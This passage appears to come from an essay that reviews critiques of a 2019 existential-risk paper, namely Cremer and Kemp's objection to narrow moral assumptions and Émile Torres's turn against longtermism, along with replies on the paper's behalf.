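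On this view, a small group's moral assumptions could shape policies that affect everyone. Researchers who share the same blind spots may miss important routes to catastrophe, spend money on the wrong ones, or recommend remedies that are themselves dangerous. Grba gives the example of Bostrom's discussion of using constant, AI-assisted surveillance to protect against destructive technologies. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of people to help decide which risks matter and what to do about them.

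Like Thorstad, Cremer and Kemp criticize a shared way of reasoning more than the 2019 paper itself, but parts of their criticism fit the paper well. All fourteen authors listed addresses in Europe or North America, and they derived their five candidate priorities from total utilitarianism. Priority (C) is to speed up technological breakthroughs, but none of the five is to slow a technology down or give it up, which are options Cremer and Kemp complain that the field dismisses. The Conversation's *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed long-termism* goes further and proposes that deliberately reducing humanity's technological power might be the wisest long-term plan.

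The 2019 paper itself contains the best reply. Baum and colleagues treat total utilitarianism only as an example and also consider its rivals, so a reader who rejects it can still use the four types and the analysis of recovery after a collapse. The case against extinction also doesn't depend on total utilitarianism, since almost any moral view gives some weight to the deaths of everyone alive.

A defender could add that present voters don't represent future people either, and may favour themselves over them. That is a reason to design democratic decisions carefully, but it doesn't give researchers special authority to speak for future people. The reply from the paper also doesn't fully answer Cremer and Kemp, because the authors chose which theory to work through and which priorities to list. A broader group might have started with justice between countries, or with a right to refuse a risky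 technology, and produced a different list.

### Torres's change of view

Émile Torres, one of the fourteen authors, signed the 2019 paper as Phil Torres but came to reject longtermism. In 2017, the year of the Gothenburg programme, Torres had published a book defending the general idea. The essay *Against longtermism* (2021) recalls that book and describes longtermism as quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. An article in The Conversation later repeated the charge while arguing against technology-centred versions of longtermism.

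Torres mainly objects to treating the fulfilment of humanity's potential as a goal that outweighs almost everything else. If the future might contain vastly more people than are alive today, even terrible suffering now can look minor, and leaders might excuse great harm as necessary to protect that future. Climate change could seem a low priority if it killed many people but left the species able to recover. Total utilitarianism is especially open to this criticism because it lets large future gains outweigh present losses.

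After rejecting longtermism, Torres continued to study extinction and wrote *Human Extinction* (2023), a history of how people have thought about the subject. Grba lists Torres among the influential scholars of existential risk and also cites Torres as a critic of the field. The fourteen authors did not share a lasting view of people's obligations to the far future. Torres may have been among the unnamed authors who already disagreed with total utilitarianism when the paper appeared, or may have changed position later.
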